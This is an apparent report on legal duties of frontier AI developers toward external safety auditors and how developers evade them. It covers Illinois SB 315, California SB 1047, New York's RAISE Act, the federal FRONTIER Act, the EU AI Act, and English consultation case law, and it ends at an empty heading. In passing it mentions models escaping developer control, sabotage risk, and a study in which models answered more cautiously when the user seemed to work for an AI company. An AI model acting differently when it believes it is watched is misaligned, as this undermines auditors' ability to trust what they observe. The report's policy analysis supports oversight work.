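# Legal duties on AI developers to engage with external safety auditors, and how such duties are evaded

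## What is a duty to engage with an external AI auditor?

An external AI auditor is a person or organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's safety practices or its models against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The companies in question are the few that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The practices are mostly those meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. People usually compare this work to financial auditing, in which an accounting firm inspects a listed company's books and stakes its reputation on the result. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, makes the same comparison. The comparison is only partly apt,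 because standards for how an AI company should work with an outside examiner are still at an early stage.

Some lawmakers have tried to make such audits compulsory, and Illinois enacted a requirement in July 2026. But a requirement to hire an auditor doesn't settle most of what happens after the two sides sign a contract. The developer might open its files or overwhelm the auditor with documents, and it might read the final report closely or not at all. In this report, an "engagement duty" is a legal duty that governs these dealings. The term is descriptive and doesn't come from any statute.

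### Audits, evaluations and judgments about safeguards

People use the word "audit" for at least three different exercises, and a developer can do well in one while doing badly in another.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed the rules set by a statute or by its own frontier AI framework, the document stating how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary on the Illinois law, points out that the law's audit checks the developer against its own published framework, and does not test what the model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The audit's findings therefore depend heavily on how the developer worded the framework. The commentary gives the example of a company that says it "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find a breach of that statement, because "may" does not commit the company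 to doing anything.

In a model evaluation, external evaluators test what a model can do. They give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and measure how far it gets. They may also look for tendencies such as deceiving the user. They need not judge whether the developer kept its promises.

The remaining exercise is to assess whether the safeguards are good enough for the risk. This takes more judgment than the other two because experts have not agreed on what "enough" means. In an early example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, then reviewed Anthropic's reasoning.

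Suppose a developer promises to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and does so. The developer passes the compliance audit. The evaluation may still find that the model gives a great deal of help, and the safeguard assessment may find that a patient user can get past the filter meant to block such answers.

The vocabulary is not settled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it. Their "frontier AI audit" combines the two: the auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, they write, frontier AI auditing does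 not yet exist. (They also propose a scale of assurance levels, and place METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest of them.)

The definition is this broad because a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. This seems to be the best argument for auditing the company as well as the model, and it directly affects how much a developer has to show.

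### Levels of access

The shallowest form of access, called black-box access, lets the examiner type requests into the model and read its answers, as a customer would. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only this kind of access, and often only to the version on public sale.

Besides being shallow, querying may not show a recognizable auditor the same behavior that the public sees. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment that the non-profit lab Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the model appeared to be talking to. The models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. This gives some reason to suspect a similar problem with auditors, though the effects were small on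 average and the finding concerns company staff, not auditors.

With full, or white-box, access, an examiner can inspect the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters set by training, and the computations that lead to an answer. Grey-box access is partial. The examiner might read the model's intermediate reasoning, which the developer may hide from ordinary users, but not handle the weights. A few government institutes have tried such arrangements, but they remain rare.

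Even full access to a model doesn't show how the company decided to release it, so auditors also need documents. These include internal test results, incident reports, records of who approved a launch, and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Records of how the company allocates its computing power can also reveal a large training run or an internal system that nobody had mentioned to the auditor.

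An auditor may also need access to the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents is as helpless as one given none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. That is one practitioner's opinion, but Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that an auditor has to know who produced a document, and what incentives the writer faced, to judge how far to trust it.

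The access an examiner needs depends on the kind of examination. An evaluator measuring capabilities can do useful work with the model alone. A compliance auditor may hardly need the model, but can do little without records and the people who made them. Anyone judging the safeguards probably needs some access to all three. Where no law applies, the developer decides what access to give. It typically grants access under a confidential contract drafted for that examination, and it has a large say in the timing, the scope and what the examiner may publish. Some developers have offered extensive access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, though the company still defines what such an offer includes.

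### The five parts of an engagement duty

A legislature that wanted to govern the whole relationship would have to settle five things. A bare audit requirement settles only the first.

1. **Hire an auditor.** The developer must appoint someone, by a certain date and at certain intervals. A careful law also sets conditions on the auditor's competence and independence.
2. **Give access.** The developer must make documents, systems, models or staff available, early enough for the auditor to use them. This part is the access duty.
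3. **Answer questions.** Access covers what already exists. An answer may have to be made for the purpose: why a team dropped a test, say, when nobody wrote the reason down.
4. **Do not interfere.** The developer must not obstruct or steer the work, for example by narrowing the scope halfway through, leaning on the auditor to soften a conclusion or punishing an employee who spoke frankly. Pointing out factual errors in a draft is not interference, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to do it.
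5. **Respond to findings.** The developer must either adopt the auditor's recommendations or give reasons for refusing. This part is the response duty. It does not oblige the developer to obey.

The parts of the duty depend on one another. An auditor who can see a developer's files but gets no answers to questions may have to guess what the files mean. Requiring the developer to respond to the audit report achieves little if interference has already left the report with no findings to respond to.

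### An invented example

Suppose a developer hires a well-qualified auditor with no ties to the company. Two weeks before launching a new model, the developer gives the auditor 4,000 pages of documents. It allows no staff interviews and takes no written questions. The auditor sends back six recommendations. The developer launches on schedule, adopts none of them and never explains why.

The developer has fully met the duty to hire an auditor, and nobody could fault its choice. It would have complied with a law that only required developers to retain an auditor each year.

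The company did poorly on access, though the 4,000 pages it provided count in its favor. The auditor would have to read nearly 290 pages a day, including weekends, before checking any statement against other evidence. The company gave no access to staff. Its refusal of interviews also breaches the duty to answer questions, because it offered no other way to ask them. An auditor who finds two inconsistent test results on pages 900 and 3,100 can report the inconsistency but cannot resolve it.

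It is harder to say whether the developer interfered. The developer did not tell the auditor what to write, but it controlled both the delivery date and the launch date, and therefore how much anyone could read before the launch decision that the audit should have informed. Holding the papers back looks like obstruction if they had been ready for months, but the project may simply have run late if the last tests finished that same week. An outsider could not tell which happened from the finished report and would need the company's internal records.

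The developer also failed the duty to respond, because it never answered the recommendations. Six refusals with reasons would have met this part of the duty, at least on paper, since auditors can be wrong.

### From voluntary testing to draft laws

External testing of frontier models began as a voluntary practice, which the main developers accepted in 2023 and 2024. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's first frontier AI bill, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that committed to it. Brundage and colleagues credit testing by the British and American government institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But a company faced no consequences if it stopped taking part. In his office's statement, Wiener called the commitments admirable but "not enforceable". Aguirre (2024), speaking for the Future of Life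 Institute, which supported the bill, said the bill was meant to hold the largest companies to testing they had already promised.

That bill was SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. A California Assembly committee proposed amendments that included the audit requirement, with a start date of 2028. The version that passed brought the date forward to 1 January 2026. The final votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*).

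The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required the developer to retain a third-party auditor each year to examine its compliance with the bill's safety requirements. The auditor was to have "access to unredacted materials as necessary". The auditor's report had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, identify any breaches and include any recommendations for improvement. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

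Of the five parts, the clause included the duty to hire an auditor and roughly half of the duty to give access. The word "materials" clearly covers documents but is a poor fit for interviews. The clause set no deadline for handing anything over, and it did not require the developer to answer questions, act on a recommendation or explain a refusal. The bill protected employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, but its list of protected recipients did not include the auditor. The developer in the invented example could therefore have defended most of its conduct. The auditor's best reply would have relied on the words "as necessary" and on regulations that a state agency was to issue about how auditors should work.

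The bill also had a gap in enforcement. Developers faced its large civil penalties only for breaches that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, these penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. A developer that merely withheld information from its auditor risked a court order or a claim for damages, but not that fine.

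Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing, as Courthouse News reported, that smaller and more specialised models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. He then convened a working group of experts, who favoured independent assessment in their final report. In 2025 a California Assembly committee again proposed third-party assessments, this time for the successor bill, SB 53, but the final law has no audit requirement.

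The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, copied the Californian audit clause almost word for word when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, including the phrase about unredacted materials, so it had the same gaps. But its penalties were better suited to the purpose. Any breach of the section containing the audit clause could cost a developer up to 5 per cent of its total spending on computing power for training frontier models, even without proof of resulting harm.

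Accounts differ on when New York removed the audit clause, but the bill texts indicate that it was gone before lawmakers approved the bill. The amended print of the RAISE Act (2025), the version they approved in June 2025, contains no audit clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an account from a firm that tracks state legislation, also places the removal in an earlier amendment, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated her own changes and signed the bill that December. NYU Stern instead says that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Lobbying may still explain the removal, but it would have to have targeted the legislature in the spring rather than the governor in the autumn. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)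 Act*, the 2026 bill drafted to replace the approved text, has no section on audits either.

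## What do AI laws now require of developers toward auditors?

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) otherwise largely resembles the earlier laws in California and New York. All three require the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls them very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also finds no comparable audit requirement in the other two. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require considerably more of developers than Illinois does, but Congress has not passed it. European law relies mainly on the regulator to examine models itself.

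### The Illinois audit clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a bulletin from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and its corporate group took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

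From then on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the company to "annually retain" a third party to perform an independent audit. It sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, and the only deadline for publishing the results runs from the day the developer receives the report. A developer could therefore hire its first auditor late in 2028 and publish nothing until sometime in 2029. A longer delay would be harder to defend, since an annual duty presumably means an audit for each year. The audit is also not tied to product launches, so a developer may release several models between audits.

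The auditor examines whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act. NYU Stern describes this as a check against the developer's own framework, which is the largest part of the job, but Section 10 also imposes other duties. The developer must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

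The ban on false statements could greatly affect how much access auditors get. Suppose a developer states publicly that its newest model refuses to help with dangerous pathogens. An auditor who has to report on compliance with Section 10 can hardly take that claim on trust, and would need at least the internal test results and might want to repeat some of the tests. The developer could answer that the results are enough and that the audit concerns legal compliance, not the model's behavior. Both positions seem arguable, and no court will have ruled on them before the first audits take place.

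The audit does not cover the Act's duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours (Section 15) or its whistleblower protections (Section 20). An unreported incident might still be relevant to the audit, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly entitled the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. This is a modest improvement on California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have given auditors access to unredacted materials "as necessary". The word "all" makes it harder for a developer to hand over only some materials, and "reasonably" should mean that the developer doesn't get the final say on what the auditor needs. But the sentence granting access doesn't set a deadline or require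 access to be timely.

The developer may in turn impose security protocols on the auditor. The Act's examples, which are not exhaustive, are limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, a requirement to read them on the developer's premises, and confidentiality terms. The protocols must serve to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. These are reasonable concerns, since stolen audit notes might explain how to defeat a safeguard. But the Act does not expressly require restrictions to be proportionate to the danger, or require the developer to justify them to anyone.

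An auditor forbidden to take any notes could make two objections based on the Act's text. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors in established fields keep records that support their conclusions. Its section on public records also exempts auditors' work papers and notes from disclosure if the state obtains them, so the legislators apparently assumed auditors would keep them. The developer would reply that the Act expressly permits restrictions on note-taking. A partial restriction, such as requiring auditors to leave their notes in the building overnight, would be much easier to defend than a total ban.

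### The report and who sees it

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. It must describe and explain any material deviations, including the rationale for them, and make any recommendations for improving the company's compliance processes. Small lapses can therefore go unmentioned. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out the rules and given them enough power to do so. Finally, it must describe the audit's methods, the nature of the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and include a lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

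The Illinois General Assembly did not require the auditor to list the restrictions the developer imposed or the requests it refused. An auditor could probably include them when describing its method and the information it reviewed. But a cautious or commercially minded auditor could describe only what it read without obviously breaking the rule.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. The developer writes the summary and makes the redactions. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the nature of each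 redaction and justify it. It must keep the redacted text for five years, and the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

The state has no explicit right to that full report. The Attorney General and the agency may ask for access, but under the Act they then receive the report "with redactions". This is a little odd, since the developer has already had to send both of them a redacted copy. California's SB 1047 would have let that state's Attorney General see the complete version on request. The Illinois Act also exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests. Legislators seem to have foreseen that officials might obtain one, perhaps from a developer who volunteered it or through a lawsuit, but they gave officials no direct way to demand it.

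### What Illinois leaves to the developer

The Act mentions neither interviews with staff nor access to models, and it is uncertain whether "materials" could include either. The security examples concern things that a person can copy, keep or carry out of a room, which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of documents. But the auditor has to judge whether senior staff have real power over safety decisions, and an organization chart is poor evidence of that. An auditor could reasonably argue that a competent assessment requires talking to those people, but that need alone doesn't bring interviews within the meaning of "materials".

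The Act also does not require developers to answer auditors' questions. The auditor must explain the rationale for a deviation, but often only the people who made the decision will know it, and the developer has no duty to share it. If the company kept no record of its reasons, the auditor could report that it found none. That report might embarrass the company, but the missing record would not breach the access clause.

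Illinois bans particular kinds of influence, such as tying the auditor's fee to the result, but has no general rule against interference. A developer that delayed documents, or told its engineers to say as little as possible, would at most violate the access clause. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the state agency, the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Like California's SB 1047, it does not include the external auditor among those recipients. The state's general Whistleblower Act remains in force and may offer other protection, but an engineer deciding whether to be frank with an auditor would want a lawyer's advice first.

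The developer also does not have to adopt the recommendations, respond to them or explain why it rejects them. Accepting a recommendation can therefore require more disclosure than ignoring it, because a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The recommendations concern processes for complying with Section 10 and need not address whether the safeguards are strong enough, so a developer that adopted all of them might still leave a serious weakness in place.

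The developer in the invented example would have a fair chance of defending itself in Illinois. Its weakest point would be whether its 4,000 pages were everything the auditor reasonably needed. It would have to publish the six recommendations, apart from any text it could justify redacting. Readers and the next year's auditor could then compare them with what the company did. This publicity may create some pressure to respond, but the company would have no legal duty to do so.

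### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, seventeen days after Pritzker signed the Illinois law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors and shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

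The bill sets out an audit for "large" developers and a more demanding assessment for "very large" ones. It measures size by revenue and by spending on AI development, both over the preceding 36 months.

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | What the developer must obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A compliance audit every year |
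| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed organization |

The federal bill's lower tier would cover a young laboratory that spends billions on training before it earns much, which the Illinois law excludes because it counts only revenue. A company with high revenue from other businesses that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years could fall under the Illinois law but not the federal bill.

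Most sentences in the annual audit clause, Section 4(c), match the Illinois clause, but there are two important differences. The federal audit covers only compliance with the developer's framework, not the developer's other statutory duties. The federal clause also gives the auditor "timely access" to records, personnel and systems as well as materials, plus any other information reasonably necessary. That wording would settle the arguments about interviews and largely settle those about models. It also suggests that the federal drafters doubted the word "materials" would be enough on its own, although a later bill in another legislature is weak evidence of what the Illinois law means.

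The federal version also gives the government more access to audit reports. Its audit subsection repeats the Illinois wording about access to a redacted report, but a separate subsection requires a developer that redacts a publication to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post the bill would create. This rule appears to cover the audit report, since the developer must publish it.

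### Independent verification under Section 5

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO's work would be closer to judging safeguards than auditing compliance, because it would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigations are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines that standard as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

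This is hard for an auditor to certify, because there is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of mass death against, say, faster medical research. A developer and its IVO could disagree in good faith about either the risk or the benefit. The bill addresses part of this difficulty through licensing. Each applicant submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them current, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a license. A developer would at least know how its IVO was judging it, though different IVOs might use different methods.

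The assessment is ongoing, with a report at least every six months, or more often if the IVO thinks the risks call for it. It also covers models that the developer uses only internally, which an annual review of published documents could miss.

The access terms in Section 5 are the strongest in any of these instruments. The developer must give the IVO timely access "upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to all other information reasonably necessary. The IVO can therefore decide what to ask for rather than relying on what the developer selects. The developer may still impose confidentiality and security restrictions, but these must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. Illinois does not limit developers' restrictions in this way. The IVO's report must also disclose any material restriction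 on the scope of the work, on access or on information, so a developer that refused interviews could expect the government to learn of it.

The bill doesn't explicitly require the developer to answer questions. But access to personnel would mean little if they could refuse to answer, and the phrase about other necessary information should cover explanations that nobody has written down. Section 5 doesn't address whether a developer may insist that every answer go through its lawyers, and it has no general ban on interference. It has narrower protections, such as the reporting of access limits and a requirement that the IVO send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. The developer therefore can't hold back an unwelcome final report, although it could still press for changes to a draft.

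### The fourteen-day reply

The bill's greatest departure from Illinois comes after the IVO reports. The steps run as follows:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the IVO a written description of what it has done or intends to do to implement the recommended corrective actions.
2. Within seven days of receiving that description, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
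3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report, which includes the key findings and the IVO's opinion.

If both sides use all their time, the IVO delivers its opinion on day 21 and the developer has nine days left. Fourteen days is little time to redesign a safeguard, but the developer only has to describe what it intends to do. The deadline mainly prevents the developer from leaving the recommendations unanswered.

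The developer has to reply, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to adopt a recommendation or to give reasons for refusing one. A company that rejected all six recommendations could try replying that it intended no action. The IVO would presumably find that response inadequate, and the Under Secretary would see the IVO's opinion within the month. A developer with a sound objection would have good reason to explain it, since otherwise only the IVO's side would be on record. But the bill relies on the developer's self-interest here, when an added sentence could have required reasons.

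The public would learn less. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report within 30 days, but the bill does not require it to publish its reply or the IVO's opinion of the reply, so outsiders could read the IVO's recommendations without learning how the developer responded. Officials may obtain the unredacted report and the supporting materials on request. They may also challenge an overbroad redaction, which the Under Secretary then reviews within 30 days.

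The Under Secretary may also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check whether the developer carried out the corrective actions it promised. The IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, or that something the developer told the government has become inaccurate. The developer must again describe its response, this time within seven days. These rules would make it harder for a developer to satisfy the IVO with a promise and then not keep it.

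Licensing gives the IVO its own reason to write down what it finds. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary would revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified failed to meet the standard, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out the fix. An IVO that raised a concern only in conversation would struggle to prove this. The rule may also encourage IVOs to make some recommendations mainly to protect their licenses, since adding one carries little risk for them.

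Section 5 does not require developers to get the IVO's approval before launching a model. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model. For less urgent concerns, the developer may release the model while the exchange of letters continues. The hypothetical developer would face civil penalties for refusing interviews, which breaches the access duty, and for failing to reply, but it could still launch on schedule.

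The duty to retain an IVO might also start late. The Under Secretary has 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers have one year to retain an IVO from the date the first license goes to an IVO with capacity to take on the work. The bill sets no deadline for granting that license. If few organizations have both the expertise and the required independence from the industry, or if the new office works slowly, the strongest part of the bill could take years to come into force. The ordinary compliance audit doesn't depend on licensing and would begin a year after enactment.

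CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the bill's independent-audit proposal at a roundtable with lawmakers, the company's first endorsement of a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill, and its support for independent audits does not show whether it would accept particular terms, such as access to staff or the fourteen-day reply.

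### Trahan's rewrite

In November 2026 Trahan began changing the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may advance the new version without her Republican co-author, Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Her version would require developers to report more about safety incidents and would add disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors with few people taking part. The bill would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

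The additions on self-improvement could widen what an auditor has to see. Much self-improvement work happens inside the company before there is a product to test, so auditing it would probably depend on research records, internal systems and interviews. But on 19 November Trahan released only a section-by-section summary, and the full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The strength of the new duties would depend on small differences in wording, such as "materials" versus "personnel", which a summary doesn't reliably show.

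Either version will have to be introduced again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

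### California's rules for auditors

In California, SB 813 concerns credentialing independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 concerns regulating AI auditors. Neither measure requires developers to be audited. They may help a willing developer find a competent auditor and help the public judge whether to trust the result, but a developer that wants to avoid close questioning can decline to hire an auditor.

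Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 contemplates IVOs working on site at developers. On-site auditors could speak to engineers as decisions were being made instead of depending on documents assembled afterwards. But the order does not oblige a company to admit them, so it is better read as a sign of where state policy may go than as an access duty.

### Evaluation by the European Commission

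The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to hire an outside auditor. Article 92 instead allows the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to evaluate a model itself. The Office may do this to check a developer's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks this way, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisory panel. Systemic risks are the Act's term for large-scale dangers from these models.

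The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It may request access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. The Illinois law is less clear about access to the model itself. The developer has no say in which expert the Commission appoints, whereas an American developer would choose its own auditor from those that qualify.

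The weakness of Article 92 is that it allows the Commission to evaluate models but does not require regular evaluations. A developer in Illinois can expect an auditor every year, but a developer in Europe may never face an evaluation if the Commission lacks the staff or sees no reason to start one. An American auditor can only make recommendations. In Europe, the developer does not have to reply to the appointed expert, but under Article 93 the Commission can request corrective measures, including mitigations where an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.

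The voluntary Code of Practice sets out a more regular arrangement. The Commission published it in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing, and to giving those evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. These commitments do not cover compliance audits.

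The commitment has two exemptions. Under one, a signatory can do without external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" or safer for the risk in question, meaning roughly that it poses no more of that risk than a suitable model already assessed. This is sensible for minor updates, since repeating every test would waste the time of a small pool of evaluators. But the developer makes the comparison first, using its own knowledge of both models, and an error would remove the outside check that might have caught it.

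The other exemption applies when a signatory searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. One example the Code gives of a sufficient effort is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. There may be too few evaluators for some risks, such as biological weapons, where the work requires rare expertise and strict security. But a developer could also make a search fail by offering poor terms, and it would be difficult to tell from the failure alone whether the cause was poor terms or a shortage of evaluators.

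### The White House Accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose terms include an external auditor. The Associated Press described it that month as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that withheld documents from its auditor would break a public promise but not a legal duty. In Illinois the same conduct could breach the access clause, though the two sides would argue about which documents the auditor needed.

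Set against the five parts of an engagement duty, the instruments compare as follows.

| Instrument | Hire an auditor | Give access | Answer questions | Do not interfere | Respond to findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Yes, every year | Materials reasonably necessary; staff and models not mentioned | No express duty | No general ban; rules on fees and financial ties | Publish the redacted report; no duty to adopt or reply |
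| FRONTIER Act, Section 4(c) (bill) | Yes, every year | Timely access to materials, records, staff and systems | Partly, through access to staff and information | No general ban; rules on fees and financial ties | Publish the redacted report; no duty to adopt or reply |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 5 (bill) | Yes, a licensed IVO for ongoing assessment | The same, on request; the report must describe material limits | Partly, through access to staff and information | No general ban; security restrictions must be narrowly tailored | Written reply within 14 days; no express duty to adopt or give reasons |
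| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | No duty on developers to undergo an audit | No |
| California Order N-9-26 | No; contemplates IVOs on site | No settled duty | No settled duty | No settled duty | No settled duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No; the Commission evaluates or appoints experts | Model access on request, including source code | Information that the Commission requests | Fines for failing to provide access | No reply to the expert; the Commission may request measures |
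| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators, with two exemptions | Adequate access, information and time | Partly, through the commitment to give information | Partly, through the commitment to give adequate time and resources | The developer makes its own decision on the risk |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Promise only | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

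## How do courts tell real consultation from going through the motions?

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away, so no court has had to decide whether an AI developer really engaged with its auditor. But judges have long dealt with a similar problem under the many laws that require a public body or an employer to consult people before making a decision. The decision-maker can easily consult without meaning it, because it keeps the final say and can hold every required meeting after making up its mind.

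Judges can't observe an open mind, so they rely on what the parties did and wrote. English and Canadian judges ask whether a consultation could have served its purpose. American labor tribunals infer motive from how the parties behaved over months of bargaining. In American environmental review, judges mostly read the finished document and ask much less about what lay behind it.

### The Gunning requirements in England

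The English test comes from a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. As Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) recounts, Stephen Sedley proposed the criteria as a barrister in that case, and the Court of Appeal later adopted them. Lawyers call them the Gunning requirements, after the claimant:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
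2. It must give enough reasons for the proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time for them to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes the final decision.

The UK's highest court first approved these principles in the Supreme Court case *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) calls it surprising that the court had not done so earlier. Until April 2013, the central government fully reimbursed councils for the relief they gave poorer residents on council tax, a local property tax. When that funding fell, Haringey proposed to cover the gap by cutting claimants' relief by 18 to 22 percent.

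Haringey made a real effort to consult, sending out 36,000 sets of documents, but it presented the cuts in them as the inevitable result of lower central funding. Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56* explains that the council could have raised council tax, spent less on services or drawn on its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses mentioned other options, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Haringey Council Tax Benefit consultation unlawful, Supreme Court rules*. The Supreme Court unanimously found the consultation unlawful.

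Under the ruling, councils may still consult on a preferred option. Haringey wrongly left out the options it had rejected and its reasons, which would have taken a few paragraphs. Without them, residents could say that the cuts would hurt but had little basis for arguing that the council should do something else. The low number of objections on that point was therefore poor evidence that residents agreed. An auditor's silence on a subject deserves the same caution if the developer chose what the auditor would read.

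The fourth requirement is the hardest to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell whether a council that changed nothing read the responses. Judges can check whether the decision-makers received a fair summary and had time to read it, but that doesn't establish that anyone thought about the responses. *Moseley* was an easier case because the defect was visible in the documents.

### Haida Nation and Mikisew Cree

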